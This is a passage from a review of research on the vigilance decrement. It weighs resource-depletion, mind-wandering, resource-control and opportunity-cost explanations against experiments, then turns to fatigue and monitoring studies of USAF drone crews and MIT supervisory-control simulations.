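The account's most direct prediction is that performance recovers after rest, and Mackworth's participants did recover after half an hour away from the clock. But a break could also help by relieving boredom. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tried to distinguish these explanations by giving some people a rest and others a different task.

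In the first experiment, 266 students pressed a key when a small oval appeared 25 mm from the centre of the screen instead of 20 mm. An oval appeared every 1.2 seconds. After about a minute and three-quarters, some rested for the same length of time, some watched for a particular letter, and some carried on with the ovals. Afterwards, sensitivity (measured as A′) had risen from 0.915 to 0.931 in the group that rested and fallen in the other two. Responses slowed by 18 milliseconds after rest, 33 after the letter task and 70 in the group that carried on.

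The second experiment had 521 students and five conditions. During the interruption, one of the two new groups remembered letters and the other remembered the positions of dots. Helton and Russell predicted that the rested group would do best, followed by the group that remembered letters, because that task had the least in common with judging the position of an oval. They expected the groups that remembered positions or watched for a letter to come next, in either order, and the group that continued with the ovals to do worst.

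| Activity during the interruption | Change in sensitivity (A′) | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.053 | −12 ms |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | +4 ms |
| Watching for a letter | +0.004 | +25 ms |
| Remembering positions | −0.011 | +18 ms |
| Carrying on with the ovals | −0.043 | +41 ms |

Both measures matched the prediction. Five groups can be ranked in 120 orders, and the prediction allowed two of them, so Helton and Russell put the probability of a chance match at 2 in 120, or 1.7%. They argued that boredom could not easily explain the result, because a rest with a countdown on the screen is hardly more stimulating than a new memory task.

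That calculation makes the test look stricter than it was. Most explanations of the decrement would predict that the group that rested would come first and the group that carried on would come last. With those two positions fixed, the other three groups can finish in only six orders. The prediction allowed two of them, so the chance of a match by luck is one in three for each measure. The differences among the middle groups were also small, so the experiment is much better evidence that rest helps than that people recover a particular kind of capacity.

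Breaks do not always help. Helton and Russell suggest that people may not really rest if they don't know when the break will end, because they have to keep watching for the task to restart. This is plausible, and an experimenter could test it by telling only some people how long the break will last. Without such a test, a depletion theorist could dismiss any break that didn't help by saying that people weren't really resting.

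### The circularity objection

In 1984 David Navon compared mental resources to the stone in the folk tale about stone soup. A traveller claims to make soup from a stone, but villagers supply all the real ingredients. Navon asked whether "resources" likewise add nothing to an explanation. If the only evidence that capacity has run out is that detection has fallen, researchers cannot explain the fall by saying that capacity ran out.

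Helton and Russell accept that resource theorists have often been vague about what runs out. They argue that it is the specific capacity people use for attention and working memory (the short-term store for holding and using information), rather than willpower in general. An experimenter can then predict which tasks will interfere with a watch before seeing the results, as Helton and Russell did with their five groups.

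Their answer makes the theory more testable but still leaves much room to adjust it. Researchers can conclude that two tasks share a pool of capacity if they interfere with each other, and that they use separate pools if they don't. Helton and Russell also acknowledge that their interrupting tasks may have differed in overall difficulty, and say that resource theory could explain the results either way.

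A physical measure of the capacity would answer Navon more directly. One candidate is glucose, the brain's main fuel, together with glycogen, its stored form. Guidetti and colleagues link depletion to glycogen in astrocytes, cells that support neurons and can give them extra energy. On this view, a fast stream of events makes neurons draw on the glycogen until it runs low.

Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to establish whether glucose and glycogen cause the decrement. Some studies found that low blood sugar had no effect on sustained attention. Stored glycogen might have made up the difference, but this explanation is convincing only if someone measures the glycogen, because otherwise researchers are inferring another resource from performance.

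### Recovery without rest

The resource-depletion account explains the benefits of rest more easily than those of Mackworth's telephone call and feedback, which gave people no time to recover. If encouragement could immediately reverse some of the loss, a lack of capacity cannot have caused all of it.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (August 2026) used feedback to test the account directly in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. They argued that, under the depletion account, feedback could improve performance throughout a watch because people may try harder. But the extra effort should use up capacity at least as fast, so performance should still decline at least as steeply. A much smaller decline without extra rest would count against the account.

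In their first experiment, 595 students spent nine minutes watching for a zero among normal and backward Ds. The characters appeared about once a second in five blocks, with a ten-second break after each block. During the breaks, 302 students saw an accuracy score, while the other 293 saw only that the block had ended.

Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block among students who did not see scores and by 0.03 among those who did. Based on the published estimates, the hit rate fell by about three percentage points per block without scores and about half a point with them. Students who saw scores also improved between the first and second blocks, while the others got worse. Both groups had the same breaks, so rest cannot explain the difference.

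A defender of the depletion explanation could answer that people seldom use all their capacity. Suppose an operator starts with 100 units and uses 60 of them. If her capacity falls to 80, she can still use 60 by using three-quarters of it instead of three-fifths. Feedback might lead her to do this, and the telephone call might have had the same effect. Her performance would then stay steady while her capacity continued to fall.

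This defence is reasonable for a nine-minute task, but it also implies that the reserve must eventually run out, and should do so sooner in people who have been drawing on it. The defence would be much less plausible if feedback kept detection steady for several hours of fast events and faint signals, or if people showed no extra decline when the feedback stopped.

Earlier studies partly test this. In several, people who had practised with feedback did better than others in a later session without it. Soldiers who had trained with feedback to spot improvised bombs showed this advantage, although their performance still declined during the later watch. The lasting benefit suggests that feedback can teach people something as well as make them try harder. But capacity could have recovered between sessions, so a stricter test would be to remove the feedback partway through a single long watch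 and compare detections with those of people who never had it.

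## The mind-wandering explanation and its rivals

A telephone call or a score on the screen can improve detection without giving the operator a rest, so people on watch often have unused capacity. Some psychologists go further and argue that watching does not use up capacity at all. They think a watch demands too little of the operator, so she gets bored, her attention slackens or moves elsewhere, and she misses signals she could easily have detected.

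### Mindlessness and the Sustained Attention to Response Task

In papers from 1997 and 1999, Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues proposed that monotonous work makes people mindless. Because nothing in the task holds their attention, they gradually stop thinking about what they are doing and respond out of habit. People still describe such work as tiring. Guidetti and colleagues explain that, on this account, the effort comes from switching from a mindless state back to a mindful one.

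Robertson and his colleagues devised the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), which reverses Mackworth's Clock Test. Digits from 1 to 9 appear one at a time, and the participant presses a key for every digit except 3. Pressing soon becomes a habit. If she presses when a 3 appears, the researchers infer that she has stopped paying attention.

But someone can press for a 3 while paying full attention, because her finger moves before she has finished judging the digit. These errors become more common as people respond faster. Robison and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback emphasising either speed or accuracy changed one or the other but not both. The experimenters concluded that the task measures how people trade speed for accuracy rather than how well they sustain attention.

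Some results from Martínez-Pérez, Andreu and colleagues (2023), in *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, support this objection. In the standard version of their task, people wrongly pressed for 41% of the 3s in the first quarter, a little over four minutes. A long watch can't be the main cause of so many errors so early. They also cite an earlier experiment in which errors rose sharply and responses became faster when between 80% and 95% of the digits required a press. In their own standard version, errors did increase with time, from 41% to 50%, so the task can show a decline, though some of it could come from growing haste.

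The SART is therefore a poor model of a radar watch, where the operator does nothing until a signal appears. It more closely resembles checking automated alerts, where an operator who has dismissed 50 false alerts in a row may dismiss the next one before looking at it properly.

The experiment by Grier and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the mindlessness account. On that account, students who pressed a key for almost every electronic part should have slipped into a habit more easily than students who pressed only for damaged parts, but their performance declined less steeply.

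Guidetti and colleagues also point out that people report more thoughts about other things as the watch goes on, which should not happen if the mind simply goes blank.

### Capacity that goes to other thoughts

In 2006 Jonathan Smallwood and Jonathan Schooler argued that unrelated thoughts use the same limited capacity as the task. An operator planning her weekend has as much capacity as she had at the start of the watch, but she gives less of it to the display, so she may miss a signal as she might while doing a second task.

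This account and the depletion account seem to make opposite predictions about daydreaming. According to Guidetti and colleagues, if watching drains capacity, people should have fewer unrelated thoughts late in a watch because they have less capacity left for them. Reports that mind-wandering grows during a watch therefore count against depletion, but only if daydreaming needs much capacity. Jennifer McVay and Michael Kane argued in 2010 that minds wander because people fail to control their thoughts. If daydreaming takes little effort, a depleted operator might do more of it.

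Researchers usually measure mind-wandering with thought probes, which interrupt the task and ask people what they were just thinking about. The method also works outside the laboratory, and the Flight Safety Foundation describes a study that used it with 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Martínez-Pérez and colleagues asked people whether they had been on task, had let their mind wander intentionally (for instance, to plan a shopping list), or had mind-wandered unintentionally (as when a memory comes to mind).

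The answers depend on how researchers define "on task". Martínez-Pérez and colleagues told participants that thoughts about how boring the task was counted as on task, so their method would class an operator preoccupied with her boredom as attentive. People may also be unaware that their minds have wandered, or unwilling to admit it. After a mistake, they may infer that they were thinking about something else.

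Probes can also change the task by interrupting it. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) put 15 probes into a task of about ten minutes. People took an average of 7.4 seconds to answer each one, so the interruptions totalled nearly two minutes. These pauses might have given people short rests, or disrupted their work by making them switch tasks. Using fewer probes reduces the interference, but leaves very few answers from which to estimate each person's rate of mind-wandering.

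Mind-wandering is only one of several reasons people miss signals. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) studied a practical monitoring task and found that diligence, distraction and daydreaming all led to failures. In a UC Santa Barbara news release (2015), Schooler said that long, uninterrupted monitoring can be draining. Interruptions break the monotony, but they also contributed to lapses.

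Those findings make a single remedy unlikely to work. Giving operators other jobs relieves the monotony but creates new chances to miss something, and protecting them from every interruption leaves the monotony in place. The study supports mind-wandering as a cause of some failures, but it also fits the idea that watching is hard work.

### Weakening control and competing rewards

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek combined parts of the older explanations in 2015. In their resource-control theory, a person's total capacity stays constant, and the mind tends to wander unless executive control stops it. Executive control is the ability to keep a goal in mind and direct attention towards it. It weakens as the watch goes on, so more of the capacity goes to unrelated thoughts.

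Suppose an operator has 100 units of capacity throughout a watch. At the start, control keeps 80 of them on the display, and the other 20 go to unrelated thoughts. The share on the display then falls by one unit a minute. Her wandering thoughts will start to hurt her performance after 20 minutes if the task needs 60 units, and after 40 minutes if it needs only 40.

Depletion and resource-control theorists both expect a steeper decline in harder tasks, so finding one does not settle the argument between them. In depletion theory, the decline is steeper because harder judgements use capacity faster. Resource-control theorists expect it even if people's minds wander equally often in easy and hard tasks, because a harder task leaves less capacity to spare for other thoughts.

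The theory does not fully explain why control weakens. Thomson and his colleagues suggested that people learn how rare signals are and adopt a less effortful way of watching. Hemmerich and colleagues consider this part of the theory rather abstract. The theory could also be combined with the depletion account, because executive control might itself be the capacity that runs down.

Robert Kurzban and colleagues offered another answer in 2013, in a general theory of mental effort called the opportunity-cost model. Someone doing one task gives up the chance to use her attention for something else. Her mind weighs the benefits of continuing against that loss, usually without her awareness. When the alternatives seem more worthwhile, she puts less into the task. On this view, the feeling of effort is a sign of what she is giving up, so a watch can feel exhausting even if it hasn't depleted any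 mental resource.

In a hypothetical example, an operator might value watching the display at 10 points and her most attractive unrelated thought at 6. After 40 minutes without a signal, watching seems worth only 5, so her attention shifts to the thought. A message that a suspect has just left a nearby house might raise the value of watching to 12, and her attention would return to the display at once. Mackworth's telephone call could have worked this way.

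His warning about the aircraft in a danger zone fits less well. It should have made watching seem more worthwhile, but it did not improve detection, perhaps because people also had a second display to watch.

Navon's charge of circularity also applies to the opportunity-cost model if missed signals are the only evidence that other thoughts had become more valuable. A useful test has to change the value of the task first, for example by offering money, and then measure performance.

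| Explanation | What changes during the watch | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Capacity runs down | Rest, or fewer and easier judgements |
| Mindlessness | Habit replaces deliberate attention | A less monotonous task |
| Mind-wandering | Capacity goes to unrelated thoughts | Anything that keeps thoughts on the task |
| Resource control | Control over capacity weakens | Support for control, such as reminders of the goal |
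| Opportunity cost | Other uses of attention seem more worthwhile | Rewards, or higher stakes |

### Does control weaken as detections fall?

Resource-control theory requires executive control to decline during a watch. Two early tests did not support it. In one, executive control stayed steady, but the task was one on which people often improve with practice. In the other, people who had first worn down their executive control did no worse on a watch than people who had not.

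Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, measured executive control and vigilance in the same session. They reanalysed data from 617 people, about half of whom had done the task online, and kept 589 after exclusions. The participants worked for 33 minutes without a break. On most trials they saw a row of five arrows and reported which way the middle one pointed. They were slower and made more mistakes when the other four pointed the opposite way. The larger this difference, the less well executive control is keeping out the distracting arrows.

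The critical signals came on a fifth of the trials, when the middle arrow was out of position and people had to press a different key. On another fifth, a counter appeared, and people stopped it as fast as they could.

The distracting arrows interfered more as time passed, so executive control did weaken, and people also detected fewer displaced arrows. Luna and colleagues then compared the third of participants whose control had declined most with the third whose control had not declined. Detections fell in both groups, but more steeply in the group whose control had declined. A reanalysis of a separate study with 340 people gave a similar result.

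This favours resource-control theory, but only weakly. Across individuals, the correlation between the decline in control and the decline in detections was −0.14, so differences in one accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other. Responses to the counter fit the theory even less well. They slowed significantly in both groups and, if anything, more in the group whose control had held steady.

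The weak correlation may be partly due to imprecise measurement. Luna and colleagues found that their measure of each person's decline in control was unreliable, which makes a correlation look smaller than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

With reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, for example, an observed correlation of −0.14 would correspond to a true correlation of about −0.5. Imprecise measurement would also have put some people in the wrong group, so the decline among people whose control seemed steady is not decisive evidence against the theory.

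Even a stronger correlation would not show that weakening control causes people to miss signals, because growing sleepiness or a decision to stop trying could cause both the weakening and the misses. The data also include no thought probes, so they cannot show whether people were thinking about unrelated things when their attention left the arrows.

### Does mind-wandering cause the decline?

During a watch, detections usually fall and mind-wandering usually increases. This alone is poor evidence that one causes the other, because any two things that change over time will seem related. Better evidence would be that the people whose mind-wandering increases most are also the people whose performance declines most. Anthony Zanesco and colleagues found a strong association of this kind in 2024, in a large group of military personnel who performed a 20-minute SART.

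Schwartzman and colleagues repeated the analysis with 310 students, who did a ten-minute version of the task online. About one digit in 20 was a 3. At each probe, the students rated their attention from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task).

Accuracy, measured as A′, fell by about 7% between the first and last thirds of the task. The average rating of mind-wandering rose from 1.44 to 1.82, so most students still considered themselves largely on task at the end. Students whose mind-wandering increased more tended to lose more accuracy, with a reported correlation of −0.48 between the two changes.

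That figure may be unreliable. To calculate it, the researchers had to estimate how much the change in accuracy varied from person to person. Their published estimate of this variance is negative, which is impossible, and the correlation comes out at about −0.48 only if the variance's minus sign is ignored. The negative estimate may be a misprint, or the model may have fitted the data badly. Each third of the task contained only five 3s, so a single mistake could change a student's accuracy considerably.

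Response times provide firmer evidence because the estimates do not have the same problem. They became more erratic as the task went on, and this change correlated at 0.38 with the increase in mind-wandering. The result supports a link between mind-wandering and unsteady performance, but not necessarily between mind-wandering and missed signals.

Students who said they were more motivated or interested had a smaller increase in mind-wandering, and their response times stayed steadier, but their accuracy did not decline measurably less. If mind-wandering caused most of the decline in accuracy, motivated students' accuracy should have declined less, although with so few 3s in the task, this difference could easily have gone undetected. The students also gave these ratings at the end, when their performance may have influenced how motivated they said they had been.

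Schwartzman and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that mind-wandering contributes to the decrement. They acknowledge that the results do not distinguish between resource-control theory and the opportunity-cost model, since both predict more mind-wandering and worse performance. The results are also compatible with the depletion account, because people might start to daydream as they run out of capacity for the task.

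Experiments that change mind-wandering directly are better tests of cause. Martínez-Pérez and colleagues tried to increase it by passing a weak electric current through the scalp over the left front of the brain. Their 78 participants did an 18-minute SART with 20 thought probes. Half received the current throughout, while the others received it only briefly at the beginning and end, so that both groups would feel a similar tingling.

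The researchers also used two versions of the task. In the standard version, people withheld their response to the digit 3, which was one digit in nine. In the other, they withheld it for both 3 and 7. The researchers called the standard version more demanding because people make more errors when they rarely have to withhold a response.

| | Early in the task | Late in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly held back, standard version | 59% | 50% |
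| Correctly held back, version with two digits | 65% | 66% |
| Mind-wandering, brief current | 33% | 42% |
| Mind-wandering, continuous current | 35% | 53% |

(Early and late are the first and last quarters for the responses, and the two halves for mind-wandering.)

Of the two factors, only the version of the task affected the decline in performance, and only the current affected mind-wandering. Martínez-Pérez and colleagues concluded that the decline and mind-wandering have different causes, and that depletion explains the decline better than resource-control theory does.

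The first half of that argument is weak. In resource-control theory, people's minds can wander equally often in two tasks while performance suffers only in the harder one, as in the example with 100 units. The mindlessness account can also explain the result, because people who press for eight digits out of nine have more opportunity to form a habit than people who press for seven. The standard version also may not use more capacity, since people have to remember only one digit instead of two.

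The effect of the current is harder to explain by mind-wandering. By the second half, people receiving it were off task at 53% of probes rather than 42%, yet they made no more errors. But the expected increase in errors may have been too small to detect. If mind-wandering lowered the chance of correctly holding back by 20 percentage points, an extra 11 points of mind-wandering would reduce average accuracy by only about two points. Individual scores had a standard deviation of more than 20 points, so a two-point difference could not be reliably detected with about 39 people per group.

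The researchers also found no significant correlation between mind-wandering and the decline in performance. The estimated correlation was −0.21, in the direction the mind-wandering account predicts, and with 78 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.41 to 0.01. The researchers compared each person's decline with their total mind-wandering, whereas Schwartzman and colleagues used the increase in mind-wandering over time. Someone whose mind wanders constantly from the start may perform badly throughout without getting worse.

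Martínez-Pérez and colleagues cite another experiment consistent with their own, in which background music reduced mind-wandering during a reaction-time task but did not stop responses from slowing. Together, the two experiments suggest that mind-wandering is not the whole cause of the decrement, though it could still contribute to a smaller degree. Researchers have also not always managed to change mind-wandering with electric currents.

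### Feedback and rewards

If people withdraw attention because a task no longer seems worth the effort, feedback or rewards should restore some of that attention. In the first experiment by Robison and colleagues, described earlier, feedback in the form of accuracy scores greatly reduced the decline over nine minutes. In their second experiment, 99 students did the same task for 18 minutes.

Based on the published estimates, sensitivity fell by about 0.12 per block without scores and 0.06 with them. The hit rate fell by about 2.6 percentage points per block without scores and 0.8 with them, or about 23 and 7 points over the whole task.

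Feedback therefore helped substantially in the longer task but did not eliminate the decline. Robison and colleagues favour a group of theories they call resource sharing, which includes resource control and opportunity cost. In these theories, people can keep more of their capacity on the task if they have a reason to. A depletion theorist could answer that the remaining decline shows a reserve of capacity running down.

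Their third experiment, with 281 students and again lasting 18 minutes, could have tested that answer. Some students saw their scores throughout, some only during the first half, and some never. If feedback had merely led people to use up a reserve faster, those who lost it halfway should have done especially badly afterwards.

But feedback made no difference even in the first half, so removing it could not reveal much. Performance declined by similar amounts in all three groups, as did the students' ratings of their own motivation, so the result favours none of the accounts.

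Robison and colleagues looked for a reason and found that these students, from the highly selective University of Notre Dame, had scored much higher on reasoning tests than those in the first experiment. In the combined data, feedback helped people with low scores most and people with the highest scores hardly at all. The researchers suggest that people who reason well may already notice when their performance is slipping and correct it. They had not planned this analysis, and because the experiments took place at different universities, other differences may be responsible.

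Four earlier studies also found no benefit from feedback, although many more found that it helped. False feedback can help too, as can asking people to judge their own performance. Feedback may therefore help by prompting people to think about how well they are doing, rather than through the information it gives them. Thought probes might have the same effect and so reduce the decline that researchers use them to help explain.

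The effect of feedback also does not show where attention goes when it leaves the task. Robison and colleagues did not ask participants about unrelated thoughts. Thought probes would have supported the mind-wandering account more directly if they had shown that feedback reduced mind-wandering and that performance declined less in people whose minds wandered less. Without probes, we can't tell whether people were daydreaming or trying less hard.

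Rewards raise the value of watching more directly. Luna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were unexpectedly offered a chance to earn money after working for an hour. Their performance partly recovered. In another experiment, performance declined less when people expected to lose a large sum for a mistake. High stakes may have a similar effect. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study in which people examining mammograms did not get worse at detecting signs of cancer over time.

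These results fit the opportunity-cost model better than a simple version of depletion, because money does not restore capacity. Perhaps the recovery was only partial because the reward was too small to compete with the participants' other thoughts, or because an hour's work had also reduced their capacity. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, rewards during a watch can improve performance only briefly.

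One unproven theory, which combines depletion with opportunity cost, would explain such a short improvement. In this theory, the brain saves its stored glycogen for work that seems worthwhile. A reward leads it to release some of that glycogen, so performance recovers until the extra fuel runs low.

Curley and colleagues describe another combined theory, in which people alternate between effort and very short breaks, called microlapses. The longer they work, the more they want to stop, but they can make an extra effort when their performance slips. An operator in this state might look attentive and detect most signals, but her response to a sudden event would depend partly on whether it came during a microlapse.

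## Drone crews and sensor operators, 2000 to 2026

The US Air Force flies its Reaper drones from ground control stations that can be thousands of miles from the aircraft, as it did with the older Predators until 2018. A pilot flies the drone, a sensor operator steers its cameras, and intelligence staff work on the same mission. In 2005, crews in Nevada flew Predators over Iraq and Afghanistan. Other crews near the fighting launched the aircraft, handed control to the Nevada crews and could take it back for landing.

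Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018), in *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, write that Reaper crews follow vehicles, guard convoys, look for insurgents planting roadside bombs, and fire weapons. But much of the job is waiting. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, quote a Predator pilot who described "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake until someone walks out". He estimated that about 90% of the job was boring and about 10% was urgent, when the crew had to fire at an important target.

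### How the work differs from a radar watch

A wartime radar operator looked for one kind of echo on a crude display, whereas a drone's sensor operator watches people, animals, vehicles and shadows whose meaning depends on what the crew already knows. A man carrying a spade past a house may be a farmer or may be about to bury a bomb. The operator has to remember who lives there and what usually happens at that hour. This reliance on memory makes a loss of sensitivity more plausible, but such losses usually occur when events come in quick succession, which they do not on a quiet street.

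A sensor operator also has to keep the camera on its subject, talk to the pilot and answer messages. When Scheiman and colleagues gave Reaper crews a questionnaire about attention, both pilots and sensor operators rated themselves better at concentrating on one thing than at switching between tasks. That suits the long wait for something to happen better than the moment when it does and they have to switch between tasks.

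The crew also have to watch the aircraft as well as the ground. A pilot on board can hear an engine falter or feel the wings shake, but a drone pilot has to notice a reading on a screen. Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, describe much of the job as passive monitoring of automated systems, with the crew staying alert for malfunctions.

Several people can watch the same picture from a drone, and they can go home while the drone stays in the air. The US Defense Department argued in a 2005 plan that limits on crew duty no longer restricted how long an aircraft could fly, because commanders could change crews as often as human attention required. But Tvaryanas and colleagues report that a research review from the same year found too little evidence to say how long drone crews should work.

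### Predator crews before and after a shift

Tvaryanas and colleagues tested 28 people at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in April and May 2005, while they were flying combat missions. Twelve were pilots, 13 were sensor operators and three were intelligence staff. They worked day, evening or night shifts of eight and a half hours. Pilots and intelligence staff changed shifts every one or two weeks, and sensor operators every 90 days.

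Before and after a shift, each person spent ten minutes pressing a button whenever a counter appeared, much as in the experiment by Lim and colleagues described earlier. Responses were 10.9% slower after the shift. The slowest tenth of responses took 17.8% longer, and the fastest tenth took 7.1% longer. Average response times increased most on the night shift.

Responses slowed between the two tests, but the number of lapses, which Tvaryanas and colleagues define as responses longer than half a second, did not change significantly. Their results therefore do not support their view that more frequent lapses caused the slowing. Even the fastest responses slowed, which suggests a more general effect. The evening crews did have fewer lapses after work than the day or night crews.

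The 12 pilots also flew a short manoeuvre in a simulator before and after the shift. After it, they controlled altitude slightly better, perhaps through practice, but their airspeed errors nearly tripled on average. Tiredness may have hurt airspeed control because it needed the most thought. The simulator displayed how fast altitude and heading were changing, but the pilots had to work out how fast airspeed was changing in their heads.

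These results mostly concern shifts and sleep. The time between the two tests varied, but people had been awake for hours longer by the second one, and a full night shift ran from late evening to early morning, when the body clock is near its lowest point. The tests also came after the watch had ended, and a short break or a change of task can restore much of the attention lost during a watch. Someone who missed half the events in her last hour at the screen might still do well on a new ten-minute task in another room.

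Tiredness was common among the Predator crews. About 54% met the researchers' questionnaire criteria for a sleep disorder caused by shift work, compared with 7% of a group who flew on airborne radar aircraft. Yet the Predator crews' reaction times before a shift did not differ significantly from those of rested pilots in another study, so people who felt worn out could still respond quickly for ten minutes.

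Two-thirds of the group rated the work moderately boring or worse, including 92% of the pilots and 62% of the sensor operators. People who were more bored had slower reactions, with a correlation of about 0.4, but the study does not show that a boring shift made them slower. The correlation was nearly the same before the shift as after it, and boredom did not predict how much a person slowed down during the shift. Perhaps people who were already sluggish found the job duller.

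### Reaper crews on twelve-hour shifts

More than a decade later, commanders of an undermanned special operations squadron asked for a fatigue study. They had lengthened shifts from eight hours to 12, with five days on and two off, and were overriding the usual limits on flying hours to keep missions going. Scheiman and colleagues surveyed 72 of the squadron's 145 Reaper pilots and sensor operators before and after missions, and interviewed them during breaks.

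Before missions, pilots reported feeling sleepy on 30% of the questionnaires and sensor operators on 16%. Afterwards the figures were 48% and 38%. People could take part on more than one day, so these are shares of questionnaires rather than of people. Judging from the percentages, pilots completed about 64 questionnaires before missions and 46 afterwards. If the most tired people skipped the second questionnaire, the true increase was larger.

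In the survey, crew members also rated their own performance at different points in a shift, from −3 (worst) to 3 (best), with 0 as their average.

| Average rating | At the start | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM shift | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| PM shift | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

Crews on both shifts rated their own performance highest three hours in. This does not contradict the laboratory finding that detections fall within the first half-hour, because the ratings were too far apart to show a change that early. Operators also cannot count the people they fail to notice, so they may feel sharpest when they are already missing more than they did at the start.

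Hours into a shift also do not equal time on task, because crews had scheduled breaks. By the sixth hour, the PM crews had lost most of their early advantage over their own average, while the AM crews were still well above theirs. Time on task alone should affect both about equally, so the difference between the two rows is a clue to how much the time of day matters.

About 62% of those who answered said fatigue was hurting their work. In interviews, they described slower reactions, poorer concentration and difficulty switching tasks. By the fourth 12-hour shift in a row, some arrived exhausted, and some worried about falling asleep on the drive home. The researchers recommended returning to eight-hour shifts and adding staff. Shorter shifts would give people more time to sleep, but could still include a watch of several hours without a break.

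Neither Air Force study counted missed targets, so they cannot show how often a real crew fails to notice someone leaving a house, or whether such failures become more common after an hour at the screen. This is the largest gap in the evidence about drone crews, because the vigilance decrement is the claim that people miss more targets the longer they watch.

The gap would be easier to fill than it was for the RAF in 1944, because drone video can be kept. Rested analysts could go through recordings from the first and third hours of many watches, mark everyone who left a building, and compare their list with the crew's reports. The analysts would miss people too, so two or more would have to check each recording independently. A crew might also have noticed someone without reporting it.

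### How often to change crews

A 1998 simulation by M. J. Barnes and M. F. Matz, which Tvaryanas and colleagues describe, comes closest to testing watch length with military operators. US Army drone operators worked on flights of either three hours or eight to ten hours. At night, operators on the long flights detected and recognised targets less well and reacted more slowly, but performance on the three-hour flights did not suffer.

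The damage came from combining long flights with darkness, which suggests that sleepiness and time on task make each other worse. Commanders who cannot shorten every watch might therefore shorten the night watches first. But a comparison of three hours with eight cannot show whether half an hour, the limit that the Cambridge psychologists recommended for radar, would be better still.

The operators preferred longer turns because they felt they understood the situation on the ground better. They may have been right, since J. S. Kidd and R. G. Kinkade found in a 1959 air traffic control experiment that performance was markedly worse in the first five minutes after a new controller took over. If a new sensor operator also watched poorly for five minutes, poor watching would take up one-sixth of the watch with half-hour turns, but only about 4% with two-hour turns. Tvaryanas and colleagues add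 that several military drone accidents happened during or after a handover between crews.

They also cite a 1999 report in which air traffic controllers made errors most often in their first 15 minutes in position, and nearly half of all errors in the first 30. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every turn includes a first half-hour but many end within an hour. The RAF's analysts had allowed for this in their patrol records.

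A good handover could reduce how much knowledge of the scene is lost when operators change. Shifts at Nellis overlapped by half an hour, and each began with a mission briefing. If the incoming operator also watched the video beside the outgoing one for a few minutes, she would know which cars belonged at a house under surveillance before she had to watch it alone. In 1984 Joel Warm recommended keeping continuous monitoring under four hours, and a crew could change the person at the screen far more often than it changed shifts.

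The Air Force's monthly and quarterly limits on flying hours do not control how long an operator watches the screen without a break. Someone can stay within them whether they fly in one-hour turns or sit at the screen all night. Hours flown were also a poor guide to tiredness among the pilots and sensor operators whom Tvaryanas and colleagues studied, all of whom were within the limits.

### Four quiet hours at MIT

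Researchers can use simulations to measure what people do during a quiet mission, though the participants are usually students instead of crews. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) reports an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 30 people each supervised a team of unmanned vehicles for four hours. Software planned the routes. The participants told the vehicles where to search, identified what they found and approved attacks on hostile targets. There were only four targets to find, two of them hostile.

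The software prompted participants to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. This required work took an average of 1.9% of the four-hour mission, or about four and a half minutes, but participants spent 11.4% of the mission, or about 27 minutes, using the controls. That share hardly differed between the groups. Participants also checked plans without being prompted and ordered extra searches.

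Three people worked in each room, where they could read, use their phones or talk, and cameras recorded them. On average, they gave the display their full attention 34% of the time. For 22% of the time they watched it while doing something else, such as eating or stretching, and for 44% they did not look at it. Full attention fell in the second hour and again in the third, then levelled off.

This shows that people looked away more as time passed, but not that they missed more targets. With four targets in four hours, Hart could not calculate a detection rate for each hour. The cameras also could not record mind-wandering, so someone who stared at the map while thinking about something else would have counted as fully attentive.

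The work was so light that depletion seems unlikely to explain the whole decline. Hart's figure for busy time excludes watching, which a depletion theorist could argue takes effort even when the hands are still. But participants chose to do about six times as much work as they had to, which suggests that they had spare capacity and wanted to use it. The opportunity-cost explanation fits this behaviour better, since books and conversation were available and the display rarely offered anything more interesting.

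People who paid more attention to the display tended to find and destroy targets faster, but the correlation was weak (0.37) and fell just short of statistical significance. The best performer was fully attentive for 75% of the mission, while three of the other seven top performers were fully attentive for only 31%, 21% and 17% of it.

According to Mkrtchyan and colleagues, the second-best participant was distracted for about 45% of the time but kept switching back to the task. This can work when targets stay in view for a long time. If a vehicle is in view for ten minutes and the operator never looks away for more than five, she will have a chance to see it. The same habit would fail at a compound where someone crosses the yard in ten seconds.

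Hart also found that busier people did better at finding and destroying targets, and suggested that keeping operators occupied improves performance. But finding more targets may be part of the reason they were busier, because busy time included the minutes spent identifying targets and approving attacks.

The software tracked targets automatically, and each additional percentage point of busy time was associated with about 0.6 points less time on target. People who kept adjusting the software's plans seem to have disrupted tracking that was already going well. A commander who wants to keep a bored operator active should therefore give her work that does not interfere with the automation.

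Six of the eight top performers had military experience, compared with 43% of all participants. People who played video games were slower to destroy hostile targets. Eight people are too few to justify choosing operators based on military experience or video game use.

### Chimes, blue light and something to do

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to develop a remedy from the second-best participant's habit. Nine MIT students each completed two four-hour missions, one with doorbell-like chimes that reminded them to attend to the display and one without. The chimes came more often, then less often, in a regular cycle to encourage the students to alternate between attention and rest.

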